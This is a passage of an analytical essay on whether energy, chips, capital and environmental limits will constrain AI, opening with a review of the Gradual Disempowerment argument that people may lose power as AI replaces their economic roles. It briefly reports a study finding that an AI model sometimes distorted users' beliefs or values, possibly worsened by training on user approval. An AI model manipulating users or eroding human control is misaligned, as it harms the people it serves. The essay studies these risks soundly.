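*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises a similar worry from nearly the opposite starting point. They think that economies, governments and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because they can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI ever rebels.

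Losses of human influence could reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies for its revenue has less reason to listen to voters. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, because a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently, and that this could be an existential catastrophe.

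In the superorganism account, the economy's need for human labour is part of the problem. Hagens complains that the purpose of a modern human is increasingly to produce surplus for the market. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the same need protects people. Hagens thinks the economy has long been out of control, while Kulveit and colleagues think people still have leverage that they could lose. The gains in income and health since 1990 fit the second view better, at least for humans. Hagens's view fits better for animals and the climate, which never had any leverage.

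People's leverage over a government depends partly on how much of the economy's work they do. If they do 60 percent of it, a month-long general strike cuts a year's output by about 5 percent, which a government would find hard to ignore. If they do 5 percent, the same strike cuts output by about 0.4 percent. Governments also rely on people's work for tax revenue. Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of the US government's revenue, and most of that comes from wages.

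Oil states are the nearest thing to a historical test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can last even when a government no longer needs taxpayers, though Norway still needs its people for almost everything else.

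Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) builds on the comparison with oil, arguing that powerful people will stop investing in everyone else once AI can do their work. Drago and Laine recommend spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before that happens. Amodei accepts much of the argument. He writes that democracy rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and worries that this protection is already weakening. He proposes progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies.

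*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also offers some early evidence about individuals. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs or values, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects, so training models on user approval could make the problem worse. However, the study concerns personal dependence and is little evidence of whether governments will stop needing citizens.

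The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most influential groups in many democracies, because they vote and own property. AI systems that faithfully served their users could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. But pensioners' votes and property depend on institutions that working people still run and defend. Nobody knows how secure those rights would be if hardly anyone worked.

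## Energy, materials and capital as limits on AI scaling

AI can take over most human work only if it keeps improving, which so far has required ever more electricity, chips and money. The supply of each is limited. If AI reached one of these limits soon, its growth might slow before people lost control of it.

### World totals and local shortages

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the most widely used figures. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17 percent in a year. Use by centres that specialise in AI rose 50 percent. All data centres together used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The IEA expects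 them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity.

That forecast implies growth of 14 percent a year, or a doubling about every five years, whereas the computing behind leading models grows fivefold every year. The gap is so wide partly because much of the work data centres do is not AI, and partly because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

Other forecasts are much higher. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that American AI data centres could draw 100 gigawatts (GW) by 2030 if the trend continues, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. Drawing that much power constantly, they would use about 880 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA expects from every data centre in the world. Unlike Ostrovsky, the IEA assumes that equipment shortages will hold construction back.

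Electricity shortages are mostly local, because companies build data centres close together. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many will never be built, but the grid operator has to plan before it knows which ones will be.

The effect of data centres on electricity prices is less clear. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity in the American mid-Atlantic and Midwest cost 76 percent more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the increase. Some observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts instead. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in the states with the most data centres, because selling more power spreads a grid's fixed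 costs over more units.

### Queues for equipment

The table combines lead times from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's report, with estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years |
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
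| New factory for advanced chips | 4–5 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |

Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, yet manufacturers are wary of building new factories. Developers who can't get a grid connection have proposed 70 GW of power plants on their own sites, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. These plants are also expensive. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and the IEA finds that powering a centre reliably with on-site gas takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the centre uses.

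A shortage of the specialized fast memory that AI chips need also limits chip supply. The shortage began in late 2025, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

Copper is a smaller problem. A Microsoft data centre near Chicago used about 27 tonnes per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. At the Chicago rate, that capacity would contain about 800,000 tonnes of copper, or 3 percent of what the world refines in a year. But new mines often take more than 15 years to open, so data centres will compete with power grids and electric cars for copper.

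Gallium, which is used in power electronics, is more vulnerable. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres could need more than 10 percent of the current supply by 2030. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium and banned exports to the United States for most of 2025.

Water use is also small in total. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Google used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, or about 30 million a day. He estimates that 40 of the 120 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley use the same amount. A single large site can still strain supplies in a dry district. Cooling that evaporates less water is available, but it usually takes more electricity.

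### How far training can scale by 2030

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took, will probably be feasible by 2030.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model that took 4 × 10^25 calculations on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the work done per unit of energy, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

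27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW

Epoch AI then estimated the largest run that each input would allow.

| Input | Largest run by 2030, in calculations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within a run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

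The limit in the last row arises because some steps in training have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips a company owns. Power was the input most likely to run short first, followed by chips, but the ranges are so wide that this order is uncertain.

Epoch AI has since become less worried about power and more worried about time. Ostrovsky now expects the largest runs to need 10 GW by the end of the decade, up from 6 GW in the earlier estimate, but thinks American supply will probably keep up. Electricity costs much less than chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually outbid other users for power. xAI powered a 140-megawatt data centre with gas turbines within 122 days. If data centres could cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, all of it at peak times, the existing American grid would have room for another 76 GW. This is promising, but nobody has shown that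 AI companies will switch off expensive chips when asked.

Epoch AI's concern is that lead times grow as AI companies scale up. A small company can rent chips at once, a larger one has to build data centres, and the largest would need new chip factories. Each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to the wait before investors can see whether the last expansion paid off. OpenAI's computing stock was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. That pace would produce a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

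The slowdown has not yet appeared in company spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending on computing is now tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Construction is further behind. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had 0.3 GW in operation out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, so it has to double its capacity about every nine months to finish on time.

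Money may be the next limit. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that training will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, when each leading company would be spending at least $100 billion a year on computing. After that, training could grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper.

### Getting around a limit

In *Limits to AI Growth* (2025), Eshta Bhardwaj, Rohan Alexander and Christoph Becker of the University of Toronto apply system dynamics to AI scaling. They use a standard pattern in which a reinforcing loop drives growth until a balancing loop, tied to some limit, slows it, and they trace such loops through the technology, economics, ecology and social effects of AI. They argue that companies that meet a limit find ways around it that allow more scaling for a while and leave other people to bear the consequences. They warn that this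 could end in overshoot and collapse.

Events in Memphis, Tennessee, fit the first part of the argument. xAI installed gas turbines there to power its computers instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

The evidence for collapse is weaker. A shortage of turbines or memory tends to raise the limit rather than erode it, because high prices encourage manufacturers to make more. Public tolerance is a limit that growth could more plausibly erode. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political opposition among the tightening constraints on American data centres. Each new plant like the one in Memphis could make the next permit harder to get.

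### When waste heat would matter

Some writers look much further ahead, to the point where waste heat would stop growth even if all energy were clean and unlimited. At a growth rate r, the time until energy use reaches a given level is:

t = ln(P_limit / P_now) / r

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates how long energy use could keep growing before the heat it releases boiled the oceans. The Earth absorbs 121,500 terawatts of sunlight and has an average temperature of 15°C, or 288 kelvin. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet at 100°C (373 kelvin) would radiate (373/288)^4 ≈ 2.8 times as much. People would have to supply the extra 220,000 terawatts, about 12,000 times the 18 they use now. At the historical growth rate of 2.3 percent a year, energy use would reach that level in about 414 years, and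 the average temperature would be 83°C after 400.

Naudé then supposes that artificial superintelligence raises economic growth to 35 percent a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, or 31.5 percent a year. He gets about 26 years because he mistakenly divides by 35 instead of 31.5. The correct answer is about 30 years, a figure he also gives elsewhere in the paper.

Waste heat would cause trouble long before it boiled the oceans. The table also shows the time until waste heat reaches roughly 1,500 terawatts, which would warm the planet about as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far.

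| Growth in energy use per year | Waste heat matches today's greenhouse warming | Oceans boil |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 195 years | 414 years |
| 31.5% | 14 years | 30 years |

The first row is a sound argument against endless growth in energy use on Earth. The second depends on very strong assumptions. In it, the economy after 30 years would be about 36,000 times its present size and would still need about a third as much energy per dollar as it does now. The 0.9 comes from a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one rises when the other does.

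Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the boiling point is 333 years away if energy use grows by 3 percent a year and 67 years away if it grows by 15 percent. Data-centre power has recently grown at the higher rate, but the 67-year estimate applies only if all the world's energy use grows that fast. If only data centres grew at that rate, starting from their present average of about 55 GW, reaching the boiling point would take about a century. They also point out that scarce electricity would become expensive and make AI less profitable, so growth would probably slow long before heat stopped it.

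In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "6.5-year countdown", Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI's waste heat as a tenth "planetary boundary", alongside limits such as those on climate change and fresh water. AI's direct heat is far too small to matter that soon. If its 30 GW doubled every ten months for that long, it would reach about 7 TW, which would warm the planet less than 0.5% as much as greenhouse gases do. The carbon dioxide from gas-fired data centres is a more urgent concern than their heat.

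### Building ahead of demand

Companies can also overshoot demand by building more computing capacity than customers will pay for. Suppose demand doubles every year and a data centre takes two years to build. To keep up, a company must plan for four times its present capacity. If demand then grows by only 50 percent a year, it reaches 2.25 times the present level, and 44 percent of the capacity is idle. With a five-year wait, the same mistake leaves 76 percent idle, which helps explain why turbine makers are so cautious.

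In the late 1990s, many American telecoms companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow 160-fold at the first rate and fourfold at the second. By 2002 most of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused, and two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, had gone bankrupt.

AI companies are now investing on a similar scale. The IEA reports that five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026, or about $700 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, the 2026 investment has to earn $140 billion a year to recover its cost. The companies can no longer pay for all of it themselves, so construction depends on what lenders and shareholders expect from AI.

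Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing listed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, more than the company now takes in.

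Those payments would be manageable if revenue doubled twice more, which would take less than a year at the third quarter's growth rate of 47 percent. But growth had slowed from 144 percent in the previous quarter. The risk also depends on when the payments are due and how many Anthropic could cancel or pass on to someone else.

OpenAI's position looks weaker. According to The Next Web, it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown at OpenAI and even weaker evidence of one across the industry, because customers may have moved to Anthropic, which could then rent the chips that OpenAI no longer needed.

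A boom that has gone too far should leave idle data centres, but so far the evidence suggests a shortage of capacity. Memory is scarce, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it had ordered too little capacity in advance. But shortages can also inflate a boom, because buyers who expect to wait years order early and order extra, so suppliers see more demand than really exists. The accounts show that AI companies are very exposed to a fall in growth, but not that one has begun.

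A crash would probably be temporary. Unused cable from the telecoms boom later carried cheap internet traffic, and bankrupt AI companies would leave behind buildings and grid connections that others could use. But their chips would lose value within a few years, and lenders who had lost money might stay away longer.

### Earlier forecasts of a limit

People have predicted limits on computing many times. In 1999 a Forbes article claimed that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade, but in 2010 data centres used about 2 percent. More recently, Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeated an estimate that data centres could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. The IEA's figure for 2025 is less than half that. The estimate was the top of an older IEA range that also included cryptocurrencies.

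Predictions that AI would stop improving have been no more accurate. In 2023 the writer Nafeez Ahmed argued in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* that the technology behind chatbots was "rapidly approaching its own internal limits". He thought that training larger models would be expensive and bring only small gains, that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation for this reason, and that such models could not produce fundamentally new knowledge.

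OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by late 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. AI systems have since proved much harder results.

Ahmed supported his view by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that the company would improve them in other ways. OpenAI did so by training models to reason through problems and giving them more computing time to answer. Ahmed saw that one method might be reaching its limits and concluded that progress would too.

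The supposed shortage of training text has a similar history. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because they had underestimated how much of the web models can learn from and how many times models can learn from the same text.

Earlier forecasts of limits have failed, but that doesn't show that AI has no ceiling, and new warnings continue to appear. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) argues that AI's growth "may increasingly encounter" technological, economic and social limits. That may be true, but the claim is nearly impossible to refute because it gives no date or quantity. Epoch AI's prediction that a trillion-dollar cluster will slip from 2030 to 2035 is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

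### Would a limit make AI safer?

A limit on computing prevents a disaster only if AI reaches it before becoming dangerous, and the estimated limits are far above current training runs. Ostrovsky puts recent leading runs at about 10^26 calculations, so a run of 2 × 10^29 would be 2,000 times larger. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, four years of progress would multiply that gain by 64, to about 128,000. Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will be able to fully automate its own research by the end of 2028. If it can, the limits expected around 2030 will come too late.

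Even a complete halt in chip production would not immediately stop AI progress. Better methods would continue to make existing chips more useful, but progress would slow because researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

Slower growth could still help by giving people more time to respond. A five-year delay in the largest clusters is about three-quarters of the 79 months between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the date its first high-risk duties apply. An agreement to pause would also be easier to verify because huge data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI and the IEA already track them by satellite.

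Governments can loosen a limit that consists mainly of money and permits. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could reach the training scale expected for 2030 by the end of 2027, for a smaller yearly share of the economy than NASA received during the Apollo programme. A government that feared losing a race would be the most likely to try this and the least likely to spend the extra time on safety. Companies can also move to Gulf states, which are offering developers energy and capital and may have looser rules.

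A financial crash would slow the leading companies, but safety researchers could lose their jobs and large numbers of used chips could come onto the market. Smaller groups could then afford to run powerful open-weight models.

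## Efficiency, rebound and AI's effect on environmental limits

Better chips and software get more work out of each unit of electricity, but they also make AI cheaper, and people tend to use more of something when its price falls. This extra use, which economists call the rebound effect, can reduce the benefit to power supplies and the climate. When it exceeds the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

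### Jevons on coal

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run short of cheap coal. Some of his contemporaries hoped that more efficient steam engines would make it last. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" in his book *The Coal Question*, quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024). An engine that burns less coal makes power cheaper, so mines and mills that previously could not afford steam begin to use it.

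One of his examples was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, yet the industry's total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown about 30-fold. But railways were spreading in the same decades and would have needed a lot of iron anyway, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise in coal use was caused by efficiency.

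### Measuring rebound

Rebound is the share of the expected saving that fails to appear:

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

Suppose AI queries use 100 units of energy a year, and the energy per query falls by 90 percent. If people made the same number of queries, they would save 90 units a year.

| Growth in use | Energy used | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 0% |
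| Fivefold | 50 | 50 | 44% |
| Tenfold | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Twentyfold | 200 | −100 | 211% |

If each use takes a tenth as much energy and use grows fivefold, total energy use falls by half. If use grows twentyfold, total energy use doubles, which is the Jevons paradox. Economists call this "backfire" and have argued about it for decades. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), some think backfire is inevitable, while others deny that it happens.

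The table assumes that the efficiency gain caused all the growth in use. Suppose instead that use would have grown 15-fold anyway because the models were improving, and that lower prices raised this to 20-fold. Without the efficiency gain, AI would have used 1,500 units of energy. The expected saving is then 1,350 units, the actual saving is 1,300, and the rebound is less than 4 percent. Total energy use doubles in both cases, so we cannot tell from the electricity bill alone whether the rebound was 4 percent or 211 percent.

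Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020, for example, that computing in data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use rose only 6 percent. This was a slight backfire if efficiency caused all of the growth, but if the growth would have happened anyway, efficiency prevented a more than sixfold rise in energy use. The second seems closer to the truth, since people were moving much of their work and entertainment online for reasons that had little to do with electricity prices.

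### When cheaper power matters

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a rebound in computing use: efficiency improves, and demand is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price. How strongly demand has to respond depends on what became more efficient.

A reader commenting on Masley's *Jevons' Paradox*, an essay defending AI against environmental critics, points out that power is only about 10 percent of the cost of AI computing. Suppose better cooling cuts a data centre's electricity use by a quarter. The cost of computing then falls by only 2.5 percent, but use would have to rise by a third to cancel the electricity saving. Few products have demand that sensitive to price, so better cooling is very unlikely to increase total electricity use.

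Software improvements are different because they save chip time as well as electricity. A method that halves the calculations in a query halves both, so the query's cost falls by nearly half. Use then only has to double to cancel the saving. Much of AI's recent efficiency gain has come from software, so the reader's objection applies to only part of the problem.

### How the effect spreads

The fullest statement of the argument for AI comes from Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They argue that efficiency alone can't guarantee less environmental harm, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, regulation and habits. They separate several effects, of which three are economic:

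- Direct rebound is extra use of the product that became cheaper. Nvidia's chips grew more efficient, yet it shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than in 2023.
- Indirect rebound is extra use of other products. The owner of an economical car may spend the savings on a flight, and new AI features may lead people to replace a working phone.
- Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in what a whole economy produces, as when steam engines and electricity created new industries.

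The Nvidia example shows growth despite greater efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that alarming forecasts of data-centre energy use during the dot-com boom proved wrong. They don't expect AI to repeat that history automatically, and they ask companies to publish better data.

AI can also make it cheaper to extract fossil fuels. Luccioni and colleagues cite a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help Exxon Mobil expand oil production in Texas and New Mexico by 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, though some of it would replace oil from elsewhere. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) adds that AI could greatly reduce the cost of finding minerals on the deep seabed. Estimates of AI's electricity use don't include any of these emissions.

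### Energy, price and use per query

Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full report behind the IEA's forecasts of electricity demand, collect the available measurements. Google said a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that the carbon footprint of a prompt fell 44-fold. The IEA estimates that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year across the industry.

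Prices have fallen quickly too. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of about 280 between November 2022 and October 2024.

Use has grown enough to outweigh the efficiency gains. The largest providers reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold within a year. If energy per task fell tenfold while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half, the amount of work must have grown about 15-fold, or fivefold per user. This estimate is rough because the electricity figure includes training and the mix of tasks is changing.

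Simple questions can account for little of the growth. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would take less than 4 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1 percent of data centres' electricity use. Demanding tasks matter far more. According to the same report, a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text answer and about 50 when it works as an agent that reasons through several steps. If one request in a hundred went to such an agent and the rest were short answers, the average energy per request would be about 11 times that of a short answer.

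Agents also remove a natural limit on demand, because a person can ask only so many questions in a day but an agent can keep working while its user sleeps. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* predicts that even if hardware became 10 times and software 1,000 times more efficient, companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use. That is plausible as long as more computing still produces better answers, though nobody has measured how much customers would pay for the extra computing.

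Efficiency gains from hardware may shrink in future. Spencer and Singh report that leading AI chips have been doing 30 to 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year, but that this improvement is gradually slowing. The best data centres already use only 10 to 20 percent more electricity than the computers inside them, so better cooling can save little more.

### Company emissions

Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025, to about 3.5 times the 2019 level, and that its greenhouse gas emissions rose 18 percent, the largest annual increase it has reported. Emissions from electricity fell by 3 percent because Google bought more clean power. The overall increase came mainly from the manufacture of chips and servers, so an estimate based on electricity alone would have missed the increase. PPC Land puts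 the rise in Google's supply chain emissions at 25 percent.

Amazon's emissions also rose strongly in 2025, according to *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026). Microsoft's had already risen 29 percent since 2020, according to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025).

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) also claims that clean energy and greater efficiency avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about four times what the company emitted. The figure compares Google's emissions with a scenario in which it took no such action. If that scenario has the same amount of computing, the comparison assumes no rebound. But a company with old chips and inefficient software could not have afforded to run nearly as much AI, so at least some of those 58 million tonnes would never have been emitted.

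### The case for welcoming rebound

Masley accepts that efficiency may increase AI's total energy use, but argues that this is bad for the climate only if it increases the world's total emissions. When solar panels became cheaper, people bought far more of them, so the emissions from making panels rose. This growth was still good for the climate, because each panel prevents much more carbon dioxide than its manufacture releases. AI's growth could be good for the climate too if AI prevents more emissions than it causes.

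He also cites a 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues, who found that economy-wide rebound typically cancels 50 to 60 percent of the energy savings expected from efficiency. That is a large rebound, but it still leaves a saving. The review covers energy efficiency in general, so the rebound from AI could be smaller or larger.

The comparison with solar panels is the weak point, because almost every panel replaces some fossil fuel and most AI use does not. Using AI to make a film, for example, does not reduce the energy a steelworks uses. Spencer and Singh note that the models used to run factories, power grids and laboratories are often small, specialised ones that use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general models. The world could therefore have many of the savings without most of the data centres. Large models may still help by speeding up research, but that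 benefit is harder to predict.

Masley thinks AI will probably reduce emissions overall, but he expects driverless cars to raise them by making travel cheaper. Yet Google counts Waymo, its sister company's driverless taxi service, among nine products that it says helped other people cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. The list also includes thermostats and Google Earth, so the total doesn't measure how much chatbots cut emissions.

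### Savings in grids, materials and research

AI has already produced some savings. Spencer and Singh describe a system in eight European countries that adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings when electricity is scarce, which frees 2 GW. In Chile, a forecasting model up to 15 percent more accurate than earlier ones has helped the grid use more wind power. In a search for battery materials, AI predicted their properties 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations, and one candidate could cut the lithium in a battery by about 70 percent, though such candidates still have to pass testing and prove practical to manufacture.

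IEA's *Artificial intelligence* estimates that if such uses became common, AI could save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year and free 175 GW of transmission capacity. IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, which is about 4 percent of today's emissions from burning fuel and three to four times the emissions from all data centres.

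These are estimates of potential, and the IEA warns that there is "no momentum" to ensure that it becomes real. Energy companies lack digital skills, data and connected equipment. Many utilities also have little reason to change, because regulators let them earn a return on what they spend on physical assets. Such a utility can make more money by building a power line than by using software that makes the line unnecessary.

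AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The table compares this effect with the others, in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 TWh, and the world's final energy use is about 450 EJ a year.

| Effect in 2035 | IEA estimate |
|---|---|
| Electricity use of all data centres | 2.5 to 6 EJ |
| Extra energy demand from AI-driven growth | 6 to 19 EJ |
| Savings from wide use of existing AI applications | Up to 13.5 EJ |

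Spencer and Singh decline to add these figures together because some are much more uncertain than others. But by these figures, growth could matter more than data centres, which get most of the attention. If a rebound of 50 to 60 percent also applied to the savings, only about 5 to 7 EJ would remain, close to the bottom of the range for growth. This comparison is rough because the two effects partly overlap.

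The growth estimate assumes that AI makes world output 1.3 to 3.8 percent higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Energy demand rises by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of extra output, close to Hagens's rule of three-quarters. Amodei's 10 percent annual growth would have a far larger effect. If the extra output stays within the IEA's range, the agency expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI's effect on growth.

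Policy can also limit rebound directly. Power stations in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU caps the number of permits, so extra demand from data centres should mainly make permits more expensive. But the cap doesn't cover chip factories in Asia.

### Adding AI to World3

All these estimates leave out the feedback from environmental damage to population, food and industry that World3 was built to represent. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) tested whether AI could be added to World3. They added it to the 2004 version as a third source of long-lived pollution, alongside industry and agriculture.

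Guliyeva and colleagues calculated AI's pollution from the share of industrial output that goes to AI. They multiplied this spending by coefficients for carbon emissions and electronic waste, and converted the result into the model's units of pollution. The coefficients fall over time as computers become more efficient and recycling improves, but not below a fixed minimum. The model adds this pollution to the same stock as pollution from other sources. They ran the model from 1900 to 2100 with and without AI, using the standard run as the baseline.

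| Year | Pollution stock, compared with baseline | Ecological footprint, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | +0.01% |
| 2040 | +3.8% | +8.4% |
| 2060 | +21.7% | +7.1% |
| 2080 | +37.3% | +3.8% |
| 2100 | +45.4% | +10.7% |

With AI, pollution peaked later and 4 percent higher than in the baseline. By 2100, pollution was 45 percent above the baseline, and the ecological footprint, which measures humanity's demands on the land, was about 11 percent above it.

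The extra 45 percent is a modest amount relative to peak pollution, because pollution in the baseline is falling by then. If baseline pollution had dropped to a fifth of its peak, for example, an extra 45 percent would equal only 9 percent of the peak. The slow decline has a plausible cause in the model, where nature breaks pollution down more slowly when there is more of it.

Guliyeva and colleagues rightly call the work a proof of concept. They added pollution to the model and, as they had expected, found more pollution. Part of the footprint is the land needed to absorb pollution, which the model calculates from the rate of emissions, so the footprint does not independently confirm the result. The experiment shows that an AI variable can be run through World3's feedback loops, but the size of the effect depends on the numbers the researchers put in.

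Those numbers are very uncertain. Guliyeva and colleagues took some from peer-reviewed research and some from industry reports, and calculated others backwards from published totals. They say every coefficient could shift by a factor of ten as evidence improves. If the peak responded in proportion, the extra 4 percent could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40 percent.

They also try to show that 4 percent is a lot by citing an estimate that each percentage point of historical carbon dioxide and methane emissions caused $834 billion in losses from extreme heat. That comparison doesn't work, because World3's pollution stock is an abstract mixture of long-lived pollutants, not a measure of greenhouse gases.

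The baseline is also a problem because AI's pollution is a share of industrial output, so spending on AI collapses when industry does in the standard run. In reality, industrial output has not peaked on the standard run's schedule, and AI investment is growing rapidly. A baseline with more resources might give quite different results.

### What a full AI sector would need

Guliyeva and colleagues first tried to build a separate AI sector, but gave up because it needed too much data. They suggest that a future version should have its own stocks of AI capital, computing capacity and critical materials, with flows that include electricity use, hardware replacement and electronic waste. They also suggest connecting it to land, resources and investment, and including AI's savings along with their rebound effects.

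Productivity could change the results most. If AI raised industrial output by 20 percent and cut pollution per unit of output by 10 percent, total pollution would rise by 8 percent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). To keep total pollution constant, AI would have to cut pollution per unit by about 17 percent. In World3, part of the extra output also goes into building new factories, so the gain in output would keep growing unless something else stopped it.

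AI that made mining easier would postpone the resource shortage of the standard run, but it could also move the world toward the pollution crisis of the doubled-resources run. AI that made industry much cleaner would make that crisis less likely. A full model might therefore show AI either worsening the overshoot or reducing it.

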